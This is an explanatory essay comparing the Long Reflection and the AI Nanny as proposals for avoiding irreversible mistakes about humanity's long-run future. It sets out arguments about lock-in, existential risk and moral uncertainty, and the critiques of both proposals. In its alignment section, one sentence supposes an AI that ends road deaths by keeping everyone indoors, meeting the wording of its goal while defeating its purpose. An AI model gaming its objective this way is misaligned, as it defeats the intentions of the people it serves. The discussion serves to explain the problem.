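# The Long Reflection and the AI Nanny: two models for how a powerful AI might govern the long-run future

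## What the two proposals are and the problem they address

The Long Reflection and the AI Nanny are two proposals for how humanity might avoid a permanent mistake. Both respond to the worry that advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), may soon let a civilisation make choices that no later generation can undo, at a time when people disagree about what a good future would be and have often been confidently wrong about it. The moral philosopher William MacAskill proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then put off irreversible choices while it spends a very long time working out what is worth aiming for. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes building a machine somewhat smarter than people that would hold back dangerous technology for a couple of centuries and then give up its power.

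### Choices that nobody can take back

People can reverse most of their decisions with enough effort. A country that has built its railways to an awkward gauge, for example, can rebuild them. *Lock-in* is an event that makes an important feature of the long-run future, undecided until then, very likely to turn out one particular way. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a small group that lives well by oppressing everyone else and uses surveillance, lie detection and genetic engineering to make its hold unbreakable. Lock-in can also be good, as it would have been if slavery had ended in a way that permanently ruled out its return.

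MacAskill thinks a good deal of the future could become fixed soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), he lists developments that could have this effect and that he considers fairly likely within our lifetimes, from AI-enforced institutions to the widespread settlement of space. In the paper it summarises, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here means how widely possible futures differ in how good they would be, so he expects events this century to settle much of what is now undecided. The figure is one philosopher's judgement, and he says he is not confident that the developments will happen.

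An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts the possible outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but doesn't qualify, because Europe recovered. A tyranny that killed far fewer people would qualify if nobody could ever overthrow it. Ord puts the total risk for this century at about one in six, and blames it on humanity's power having grown enormously while its wisdom has hardly grown at all. He calls an outcome an existential catastrophe only if humanity can no longer turn back. If humanity stayed on a poor path for millions of years while free to leave it, he would call that a failure to achieve its potential, but not an existential catastrophe.

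This is especially troubling because people do not know which future to choose. MacAskill's evidence for this is historical, and comes from an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of international cooperation, ranked the races by moral worth and thought that women had no place in civil society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill adds that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards mostly look dystopian to later readers. He infers that people alive today are probably making errors just as large. Because this is an induction from past cases, it does not identify which present beliefs are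 wrong, so it supports waiting and inquiry more than any particular reform.

Philosophers call this condition, not knowing which moral view is right, *moral uncertainty*. MacAskill explains how to act under it with an example. Somebody offers you a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. Even if dying were only a hundred times as bad as the beer is good, the expected value of drinking (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) would be 0.99 minus 1.00, just below zero. So you should not drink the beer, although it is almost certainly fine. Similarly, someone who is fairly sure that it is right to kill one person to save five should still allow for the chance that killing an innocent person is a grave wrong whatever it achieves. MacAskill says most people don't reason like this about morality; they pick a theory as a fan picks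 a football team and then act as if it were certain. He would have them weigh each action under every view they find at all credible. This is difficult because the theories share no common unit for comparing how much is at stake, and he thinks the difficulties could fill many volumes. But he thinks it is fairly safe to conclude that a person or a civilisation that may be badly wrong has reason to go on learning and to keep options open.

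### The two proposals

MacAskill described the Long Reflection in the same interview with Wiblin and Harris, in January 2018. It is a period of perhaps ten thousand years that begins once existential risk has fallen almost to zero and people understand the world far better than they do now. During this period, up to ten billion people debate what is of value, and they refrain from settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. Ord made the Long Reflection the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity.

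The period can begin only once humanity has reached *existential security*, Ord's term for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. His calculation, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, shows why the definition includes "stays low". If humanity reduces the risk to 1 per cent a century and holds it there, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and less than 1 per cent after 500. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. If each century's risk is instead a tenth smaller than the one before (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on), the sum never exceeds 10 per cent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is just over 90 per cent. According to the post, humanity could also achieve security with a constant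 risk that was extremely small. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

Goertzel (2011) introduced the AI Nanny in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay for the futurist magazine *H+*. He worried that as technology advances, ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage, and he asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do working with terrorists. He proposed a machine that would use worldwide surveillance and an army of robots to prevent dangerous technologies from appearing while humanity worked on its harder problems.

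That machine would be a kind of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not an AGI, since it cannot draft a will or plan a vaccine trial. Goertzel wanted his system to be only mildly cleverer than people, though he suggested a gap like the one between humans and apes. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, including surgery and diplomacy. Goertzel uses the futurists' term "Singularity" for the upheaval that superintelligence would bring. He wants it to happen, but later, and on terms that people have had time to think about.

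The obstacle Goertzel saw to building a superintelligence at once and asking it to look after everybody was *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. An AI told to end road deaths could do so by keeping everyone indoors, which would meet the wording of the goal but defeat its purpose. Goertzel thought that nobody knew how to guarantee good behaviour in a machine that rewrites itself to become vastly more intelligent, and that a limited machine would be much easier to engineer. Alignment also leaves open the question that occupies MacAskill, which is what goals an AI should pursue, since a perfectly aligned AI owned by a Roman senator would have run his slave estates exactly as he wished.

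A working AI Nanny would be a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart would each be a singleton. The United Nations is not one, because powerful states can defy it. The term describes where final power lies, not how much it restricts people's lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security in the background while people pursue their own aims and hardly notice it from day to day.

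Goertzel's AI Nanny is one kind of *AI guardian*, which is any AI with the power to enforce limits on humanity while humanity decides its own aims. The two proposals could be combined, with a guardian keeping the peace during a Long Reflection, but neither requires the other. People could reflect under treaties that they enforce themselves, and a guardian could watch over a population with no interest in moral philosophy.

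### Stages and end states

MacAskill and Goertzel both meant their proposals as stages on the way to something else, though either is easy to mistake for a picture of an ideal world. MacAskill called the Long Reflection an "instrumental state", and he now treats it as one version of what he calls *viatopia*, an intermediate condition in which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet say what that future is. He compares such a state to higher ground that lost travellers head for so they can see the terrain, before they know where they should be going. Goertzel chose his metaphor for a similar reason, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. One premise of his argument is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable.

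Some of the confusion comes from the proponents' own words. In the *William MacAskill* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked what utopia would look like, and MacAskill said that nobody knows and that the utopia to aim for is an "indirect" one, the Long Reflection. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes the Nanny as a way to delay the Singularity for a set time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently. The permanent version has a source in Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which allows for a Nanny that holds the Singularity off "eternally". But in that article he was considering why the Singularity might not arrive in the next few centuries, and a Nanny that only delayed it would explain that equally well. In 2011 he had recommended a temporary Nanny.

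The distinction between an end state and a stage affects how one should judge the proposals, because an end state has to be good to live in for ever, whereas a stage can be dull or even unpleasant if it leads somewhere better. Goertzel calls his own idea odious but defends it, as he would defend government, as a necessity while humanity grows up. That defence assumes that humanity will finish growing up. MacAskill compares ten thousand years of delay with a future of billions of years and finds the delay almost negligible, but this too depends on people eventually acting on what they have learned.

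Each proposal would become an end state only if it never ended, and that could happen without anyone choosing it. Goertzel mentions the possibility of relaunching the Nanny for a couple of hundred more years if its first 200 run out and nobody has solved the hard problems. He sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a series of temporary terms could last as long as the machine did.

### Three questions to keep apart

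Much of the later argument depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: who holds power during the period, what nobody may do during it, and what ends it.

Goertzel says explicitly that the machine would hold power, whether a group of governments installs it together or one party does so without asking the rest. MacAskill and Ord say much less about who would hold power during a Long Reflection, which might have a world government, a league of states or some arrangement nobody has thought of yet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was adopting the "perspective of humanity", asking what the species would do if it could act as one coordinated agent, and he conceded that getting real politics anywhere near that would be a serious challenge.

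The two proposals would prohibit surprisingly different things. MacAskill wants to avoid irreversible steps. Passages from his book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, give locking in values and spreading across the stars as examples of what to postpone. Goertzel is concerned with danger, and his AI Nanny would block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. Sending settlers to another star would break MacAskill's rule, but the Nanny might well allow it. Goertzel would also instruct the Nanny to help abolish involuntary death, while MacAskill counts the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the course of the future.

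Goertzel's AI Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. This requirement is a *handover clause*, the part of a guardian's mandate that specifies when and to whom it must give up power. The deadline could arrive before anyone has decided what the long-run future should be. The Long Reflection has no deadline and ends when it reaches a result, which may never happen. Ord says it should last as long as it needs to. He hopes for a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later or, failing that, the best compromise between views that will not converge. Estimates of how long this would take range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum entry *Long reflection*.

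Someone also has to judge when the interim period should end. In Goertzel's design, the AI that holds power would itself carry out the clause requiring it to give that power up. In their interviews, MacAskill and Ord say humanity would decide, but they don't name a body that would declare the reflection complete.

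## The Long Reflection: definition and argument

No single text sets out the Long Reflection in full. MacAskill described it in two interviews in 2018 and returned to it for a few pages in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord gave it part of a chapter in *The Precipice* (2020), with much of the detail in the endnotes. A research agenda and a forum post also appeared between 2018 and 2022. The writers share the basic idea but differ on how long the period would last and what would have to wait.

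### From an interview to a strategy

People with different values want different futures, MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris in January 2018, so he looked for a goal that nearly all of them could endorse. He thought a long period of inquiry would qualify, provided it committed nobody to one method of moral reasoning. During that period, people would pursue only changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, more empathy and better knowledge of the world.

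In a second interview that September, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he proposed to "punt" the question of where society should be heading. Humanity would first make itself safe, perhaps dealing with poverty on the way, and then build a society that could think for as long as it needed.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, asked philosophers and economists whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that calls for a Long Reflection, and how anyone would run one. They left both questions open. The same month, the computer engineer Wei Dai listed the idea in a LessWrong post, *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, among several ways a world with advanced AI might still get hard philosophical questions right.

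Ord's book came next. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects its main passages alongside the earlier statements. MacAskill's 2022 version, quoted at length in the EA Forum essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds social experiment to debate, so it describes rules for a whole world as well as a research project. He wants many different cultures and fairly free migration, because where people choose to move gives some evidence about which societies are better. He also wants to prevent any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require international limits on the population of any one country.

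| Statement | How long | What must wait |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill to Wiblin and Harris, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | Moving to the stars; building civilisation in one particular way |
| MacAskill to the Future of Life Institute, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Anything that closes off options, including telling AI to find out what is right and do it |
| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Irreversible decisions of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars |
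| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | Further technological progress after AI, and space colonisation |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | Any act that could plausibly lock in much of humanity's future |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Many centuries | Spreading across the stars |

None of these figures rests on evidence about how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill's estimate rose from ten thousand years to a million within eight months, then fell to tens of thousands on the Lex Fridman Podcast and to "many centuries" by 2022. He reasons from the length of the future. He said that a person choosing a career should spend at least a few minutes thinking about it, and that the equivalent for a civilisation is tens of thousands of years. The comparison is loose, since if humanity has a billion years ahead of it, ten thousand years corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million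 years to about a month.

Ord instead makes the length of the reflection depend on the decision. He guesses that centuries of reflection would be worthwhile before any major irreversible change, and a longer period before a project such as settling other galaxies, since the journey alone would take millions of years.

### Ord's three phases

In Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects, and then works to achieve its potential. He explained this order to Wiblin and colleagues by comparing it to fire safety. People put out the fires and fit alarms and sprinklers, then work out how best to use their resources, and only then start using them. He calls the first phase the task of our time, because only people alive now can secure the future, while their descendants can decide what an ideal world would look like.

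The phases can overlap. Ord thinks humanity could act boldly before it finished reflecting, as long as it was confident enough in the broad shape of its aims before each step that might be irreversible. Different steps could meet that standard centuries apart. He also allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, and he wants people to look for those now.

Not everyone would have to take part. Ord told Andy Fitch in a *Los Angeles Review of Books* interview that many people might have other projects, and that anyone who wished could join the public conversation. His model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while ordinary life went on. MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating, though MichaelA guesses that MacAskill may have been including people who would help indirectly by keeping the economy running.

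In *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger questions the comparison with the Renaissance, pointing out that most people at the time had no part in it and asking whether humanity chose it or a band of artists and philosophers did. The blogger worries that the people who turn up to reflect may conclude that anyone who disagrees with them just hasn't reflected enough.

*What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022), an essay for the United Nations Development Programme, compares setting the rules for existential security to writing a constitution for humanity. A constitution limits what later generations can do but gives them a way to change those limits. The institution Ord describes would need excellent forecasters, the trust of the public and elites in many countries, and a strong ability to coordinate states, which would have to give up some sovereignty. *To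 face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a commentary that reprints much of the essay, objects that this kind of trust has to grow from communities upwards.

Ord wants such a constitution to fix very little. His guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, but he recognises that humanity can best do this by locking in "a small amount of other constraints", chiefly a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe. He would rather make even that commitment extremely hard to overturn than permanent. For example, he would not forbid deliberate extinction for all time, even though it would close off every other option, because people might one day find a good reason for it. He suggests delaying humanity's ability to choose it, or requiring a large supermajority. Enforcing the few binding international rules he has in mind would require a body stronger than any that exists.

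### The argument for reflecting first

MacAskill and Ord do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People today are probably wrong about some important values.
2. Some of the choices ahead are ones that nobody will be able to reverse.
3. Reflecting before making those choices improves the odds of choosing well.
4. The delay costs little compared with what is at stake.
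5. Therefore humanity should make itself safe and then reflect before it makes those choices.

Most of the evidence that people are wrong about values comes from past cases in which people were confident in moral views that were mistaken. MacAskill applies this lesson to his own judgement of consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes). He finds the arguments for it stronger than those against, but gives it only about a 50 per cent chance of being true because so many philosophers disagree.

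He also argues that small errors could lose a great deal of value. Some utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, and others want to improve their conscious experiences. Today the two groups recommend much the same things, since people generally want what makes their lives feel better. But a civilisation with almost no technological limits might build entirely different worlds depending on which group it followed. This argument for waiting is strongest if, as MacAskill believes, the best possible future would be astronomically better than a merely excellent one.

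Ord supports the claim that some choices are irreversible by pointing to how unusual the present is. For most of the past, people lived in regions that had no contact with one another, and they may become separated again if they settle other planets or evolve in different directions. He told Fitch that humanity is "pluripotent" for now, like a stem cell that can still become any kind of tissue. Once people have scattered, no one will be able to bring them back together to reconsider.

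To argue for waiting, Greaves and colleagues cite a standard result from economics about *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. A person who faces an irreversible decision, and who will soon learn something relevant to it, does better to wait. A company unsure whether a field holds oil, for example, should survey it before building a refinery. The result applies to ethics only if people learn about ethics by thinking about it. MacAskill's evidence is that moral argument helped break down the acceptance of slavery and the subjugation of women, and that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended women's education and right to vote when common sense was against them. But Aristotle and Kant also thought carefully about ethics, and both accepted the subordination of women. The record suggests that moral inquiry does some good when many people argue on different sides over many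 generations, but it gives much less reason to trust any one careful thinker.

Waiting also leaves the decision to later generations, who Greaves and colleagues note may have different values as well as better information. The Long Reflection is meant to let people change their values as they learn, but values may also change through *value drift*, an unintended shift in goals over time, in which case waiting would leave the choice to worse decision-makers. People at the start have no sure way to tell which will happen.

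*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives a reason to expect drift. It argues that war and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, and that engineering trains people to think carefully. A society that gave up growth and expansion would lose these checks. Its members could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put their effort into moral propaganda about who deserved what. The essay admits that MacAskill does not clearly rule out economic growth, and the objection is weaker against Ord, who expects life and progress in most areas to continue.

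The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises a different objection. He disagrees with telling people who prioritize preventing suffering that they should prevent extinction and leave the moral questions to wiser descendants. Gloor argues that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in charge, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided. He expects suffering mainly in futures that pass a point of no return and where such people never get control. He accepts that option value counts for something. His objection weakens the case for putting survival ahead of other ways of improving the future, but not the case for reflecting if humanity gets the chance.

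### What the delay would cost

Ten thousand years is 0.001 per cent of a billion years. Suppose humanity has an even chance of choosing well if it chooses now, and that waiting has no drawback except the lost time. Then a reflection of ten thousand years is worth having if it raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to anything above 50.0005 per cent. A reflection of a million years would use up 0.1 per cent of the time and would have to raise the chance to about 50.05 per cent.

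Ord estimates that the biosphere has roughly a billion years before the brightening Sun destroys it. MacAskill estimates half a billion to a billion, which could double the percentage. He also mentions that the stars will burn for about 100 trillion years, and as a share of that time the percentage is 100,000 times smaller than with a billion years.

More is lost as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates this loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. A ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16 billion, or about one in five billion. Over ten thousand years, this adds up to 0.0002 per cent.

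These tiny percentages represent large absolute amounts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies, and concluded that each second of delay in settling it loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. At that rate, a ten-thousand-year delay would lose about 3 × 10²⁵. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because a catastrophe would lose everything while a delay loses only a tiny fraction. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. Anyone who accepts that estimate should accept a ten-thousand-year reflection if it reduces the chance of a permanent mistake by at least a thousandth of a percentage point.

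The same exchange rate implies that danger during the wait matters far more than the wait itself. If staying on one planet for ten thousand years added 1 per cent to the total risk of catastrophe, the added risk would be about a thousand times as bad as the lost time. A risk of 1 per cent in every century would be far worse still. The premise that delay does little harm therefore holds only if existential security comes first and lasts.

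It also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom observed that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed, since those now alive will otherwise die before the benefits arrive. MacAskill's comparison with billions of years assumes that morality is at least partly a matter of adding up value across everyone who will ever live. He told the Future of Life Institute only that this is "at least plausible".

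### Hard cases

Under Ord's test, an action must wait if it could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the future before people are confident enough about where they are going, though it is hard to tell which actions could do that. As MichaelA explains, this leaves people free to do anything relatively minor and anything they are already very confident is good.

All these writers use the example of space settlement. Travel to other stars fits well because nobody could recall the settlers or make their descendants keep to an agreement. But Earth could supply, govern or close down a base on Mars for a long time, so Ord's test would probably permit one, at least until it could survive and defend itself alone. Ord thinks the best plan might turn out to be the liberal option of settling millions of worlds and letting each go its own way, but even that would have to wait, because humanity could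 adopt it only once.

The writers differ on genetic enhancement. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that higher IQ, other things being equal, "just seems strictly good", and Greaves and colleagues expect that improved cognitive ability might help people reflect. Ord, however, lists as a question for the Long Reflection whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in different ways over millions of years. One could reconcile these views by allowing changes that later generations can undo and postponing any that would split humanity into separate lineages. But a population bred for greater empathy might also find certain moral theories more convincing, and the enhancement would then have settled part of the question people were supposed to be investigating.

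Ord's international institutions have to exist before the reflection starts, so a world government can't simply wait until it ends. He would postpone any government that nobody could later change or remove. But a body strong enough to stop every state from doing something irreversible might also be strong enough to block amendments to its own constitution.

Digital minds are the hardest case. Greaves and colleagues list machine intelligence and brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) among the technologies likely to raise moral conflicts with much higher stakes than those over stem cells. Creating even one such mind may not be reversible. Its makers could switch it off, but if it is conscious, that may be killing, and people would have to answer the moral question they had hoped to put off. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, so a few experiments could quickly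 produce a population with claims of its own. On Ord's test, creating them in large numbers should wait. But MacAskill and Dai both place the Long Reflection after the arrival of advanced AI, and somebody may already have created large numbers of digital minds by then.

### The part left to AI

MacAskill gives AI a large role in the inquiry but not the final say. He described three separate problems to the Future of Life Institute: getting an AI to do what its user wants, getting it to serve what a whole society wants, and working out what anyone ought to want. The Long Reflection is his answer to the third, and he imagines it beginning once people have solved the first two well enough for obedient machines to run the economy.

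MacAskill calls it reckless to tell the machines at that point to find out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He would have AI systems work as moral philosophers, offering arguments and perhaps creating new kinds of experience for people to learn from. Humans would make the judgements, or gradually hand them over to the machines over a very long time.

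Dai also allows that AI might help, while Ord discusses it mainly as a danger to get through before the Long Reflection. Ord told Fitch that chimpanzees live at the mercy of a cleverer species, and that a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything could put humanity in the same position.

MacAskill thinks AI could also determine whether a Long Reflection happens. If AGI arrived suddenly, a handful of people might settle the long-run future according to their own peculiar preferences. He had somewhat more hope for a transition spread over decades, which would give societies time to prepare. When his interviewer asked how likely the whole sequence was, he called it very unlikely but possible, and cited the eradication of smallpox as a case where countries had cooperated on something comparably difficult.

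## Could a Long Reflection be reached, kept going and ended?

Some critics argue that humanity could not reach a Long Reflection without first making the choices it is meant to examine, or that rivalry would soon break it up. Others fear that nobody would be able to end it.

### Getting there

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), thinks the phases come in an impossible order. The Long Reflection is meant to start with existential risk close to zero and the momentous choices still unmade. He uses nuclear war as his example. People understand the technology fairly well and the danger comes mostly from politics, so he thinks removing the danger would take a radically different political order, perhaps a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to have a world government is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect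 on during the Long Reflection. He suspects pandemics and badly aligned AI might require political changes too.

Human enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill hopes that the people doing the reflecting might be cleverer than anyone today, perhaps because they have augmented themselves. Stocker replies that whether humans should augment themselves must be one of the main questions, and that people who had already done so might have ruled out the best future before they began reflecting. They might regret how they reached the Long Reflection, as people now regret the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution. He adds that environmental damage may be repairable, but doubts that augmentation and certain political reforms could be undone.

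In March 2020 Aaron Gertler, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, was collecting questions for Ord, and one reader raised much the same worry. The reader asked whether humanity might have to lock things in just to become safe, and imagined worldwide preventive policing that led to permanent totalitarianism or to norms of caution so extreme that they stifled free thought. Ord recorded his answers on video, but *The Precipice* suggests how he might reply. In it he warns that a politically uniform world with a single point of control could increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently fixing bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone else.

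How far this answers the objection depends on how much the rules must reduce risk. Stocker writes of eliminating existential risks, but the post *what is existential security* requires only that the total risk across all time be low. Suppose people want a 90 per cent chance of getting through the reflection itself without a catastrophe. If it lasts ten thousand years, the risk in each century can be no more than about 0.1 per cent, roughly 160 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for the present century. If it lasts five hundred years, the risk can be about 2 per cent a century, roughly eight times lower than Ord's estimate. A few well-enforced treaties might achieve the eightfold cut, but a 160-fold cut seems much more likely to require the new political order that Stocker describes.

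Ord admits that governments are not ready to accept even modest rules of this kind. In the essay reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he recalls that the United Nations came out of the Second World War, and he thinks new crises could quickly make a security institution go from unthinkable to inevitable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a similar scenario on a smaller scale, in which a disaster caused by misaligned AI might lead the American and Chinese governments to agree to a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful systems. They would renew it until they reached a consensus, while work on poverty and disease continued a little more slowly. Both scenarios are believable, but frightened governments building an institution in a hurry may not take much care to make it easy to dismantle. Stocker's objection to choices that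 people cannot take back would then apply to the institution itself.

Another reader in Gertler's thread argued that people who build an AGI that shares human values must have done most of their reflecting beforehand, and that the AGI could then speed up the rest, so the reflection would not be long. MacAskill avoids the need to reflect first by asking only for AI that obeys its users or its society, which leaves the ultimate aims open. His approach then requires those users to refrain, for centuries or more, from ordering their machines to do anything irreversible.

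### Keeping the pause

Stocker doubts that they would refrain. If a group believes that the first to explore the galaxy will win an enormous prize, it may be selfishly rational to leave early, even if everyone would be better off waiting. He compares this to the Allies' decision to build nuclear weapons, which put humanity at risk but stopped the Axis powers from building them first. The more likely somebody is to break the pause, the less any group can expect to gain by keeping to it, and the more attractive going first becomes. He concludes that if everybody knew that breaking the pause was rational, they would also know that the chance of completing it was zero.

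That conclusion follows only for some payoffs. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, leaving now at 60, and being beaten to the stars by another group at 0. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance that all the others will wait is above 60 per cent. With twenty such groups, each judged 98 per cent reliable, the chance that the other nineteen all wait is about 68 per cent, so the pause survives. At 97 per cent reliability, the chance falls to about 56 per cent, and every group has reason to leave. Rivals could therefore keep a pause going, but a small loss of trust could end it, and over ten thousand years there would be many occasions for such a loss.

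The usual remedy is enforcement, which discourages early departure by making it likely to fail. Stocker thinks this would take authoritarian institutions (a machine like Goertzel's is one candidate), and that creating them would again decide in advance something the reflection was meant to consider. MichaelA, answering a similar worry, pointed out that humanity may need decent ways of restraining unilateral action to survive long enough to begin the reflection. A world that reached the Long Reflection would therefore probably be better at this than ours. This reply is somewhat persuasive, since a world able to stop every small group from releasing an engineered plague could presumably also detect someone building a starship.

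It works less well for changes that individuals badly want for themselves. Another Forum commenter argued that a government could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease and on clearing out worn-out cells, then forbid anything that extended life past 120 for the next few thousand years while philosophers considered whether an ageless society was a good idea. The commenter thought a delay more feasible for technologies that are very expensive and offer no clear private benefit. Settling other galaxies fits that description fairly well, because nobody who paid for the journey would expect to live to see it end, unless people had stopped ageing. But MacAskill lists immortality among the developments that could fix the future's course, so his version of the pause would have to cover life extension too.

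A Long Reflection would also need people to stay committed to it. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and Stocker asks why people should give up their own interests for descendants further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living were to be mere caryatids, carved figures holding up a floor for others to dance on. Stocker thinks the only way to keep people committed might be to extend their lives until most of them could expect to see the result, but extending lives that far is another of the decisions the Long Reflection was supposed to postpone.

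How much these generations would sacrifice depends on the version of the proposal. Under Ord's, most people would carry on with their lives and would mainly lose the chance to take part in a few enormous projects that most would never have joined anyway. Forum commenters added that people readily resist change, as campaigns against new housing show, and that for most of prehistory technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years at a time. Prehistory shows that humans can live in a static society, but it is weaker evidence that they can choose to keep one, because prehistoric people were not turning down inventions they knew how to make.

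Ord cites national constitutions, which have bound people for hundreds of years, as evidence that restraint can last. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* also records this. It is encouraging for a reflection of a few centuries, but no constitution has lasted anywhere near ten thousand years.

Stocker thinks the best answer to these problems is that the reflection could be very short. On the figures he uses, all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. If computation can answer moral questions, such a machine might settle them in days, leaving little time for anyone to defect. He is not satisfied with this answer, because people would still have to avoid making an irreversible mistake during the years it took to build the computer. A reflection this short would also no longer be the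 long, deliberate phase of history that Ord describes.

### Small changes that add up

The economist Robin Hanson, who attacked the proposal in 2021, thinks it would have to prevent much more than the few dramatic acts its supporters picture, such as launching a fleet. He points out that much irreversible change comes from small local choices that happen to be correlated across people and over time. Twentieth-century cities, for example, came to be built around cars without anyone deciding that they should be. Millions of people bought cars, shops and employers moved to suit them, and within a few decades it would have cost a fortune to go back. Hanson says such change is common, and that holding it off for centuries would need far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear wars, asteroid strikes or pandemics. He thinks such coordination would deserve to be called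 world government.

This problem is harder for Ord than Stocker's is. Ord's test asks whether an action could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the future. Buying a car could not, and neither could any other purchase in the series, so a rule applied to each act separately would allow the whole change. A rule applied to the total would have to regulate what people buy, where they live and how many children they have. MacAskill's wish to limit the population of any one country shows how quickly a concern with the long run leads to rules about ordinary life.

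One commenter on the Forum tried to save the proposal by narrowing what it would forbid. A Long Reflection could allow any number of changes that were extremely hard to reverse, as long as it strictly forbade those that were irreversible even in principle and kept some core commitment to finding the truth. Someone replied that irreversibility depends on how much expense and coordination people count as available. If any amount counts, then perhaps nothing short of extinction is truly irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

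Space settlement may be an exception, since nobody could recall the settlers. Probably few other cases are as clear. A narrow Long Reflection could therefore prohibit a short list of acts and accept that culture, language and politics would drift in the meantime. Hanson seems to leave room for this, since he allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important decisions. He considers the wholesale prevention of change over many centuries incompatible with anything like our world. Ord is not asking for that, and expects progress in most areas to continue. But the drift he permits could still take humanity somewhere it would not have chosen, through steps too small for anyone to object to.

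### Whether a paused world would think well

The 2022 essay that likened the Long Reflection to a great stagnation argues that if the pause held, people would gradually get worse at reasoning, because events would no longer expose their mistakes. This is partly because ideas undergo a kind of natural selection. Some spread because they help their believers prosper, and others because they are fun to hold, make their believers look good and shame anyone who disagrees. War, competition and expansion favour the first kind. Without them, the essay argues, the second kind would win more often, even among people honestly trying to work out what is true.

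Its evidence is suggestive at best. The author mentions Japan's long isolation under the Tokugawa shoguns, which as far as the author knows produced no great intellectual advance, and argues that universities have proved more vulnerable to fashionable moral ideas than private firms, which lose money when they are wrong. But Japan was a single country and was not trying to do moral philosophy, so its history is weak evidence of what a whole world trying to do it would achieve. The comparison of universities with firms rests on the author's reading of recent politics, and commercial success is an odd check on moral beliefs, since the slave trade was profitable.

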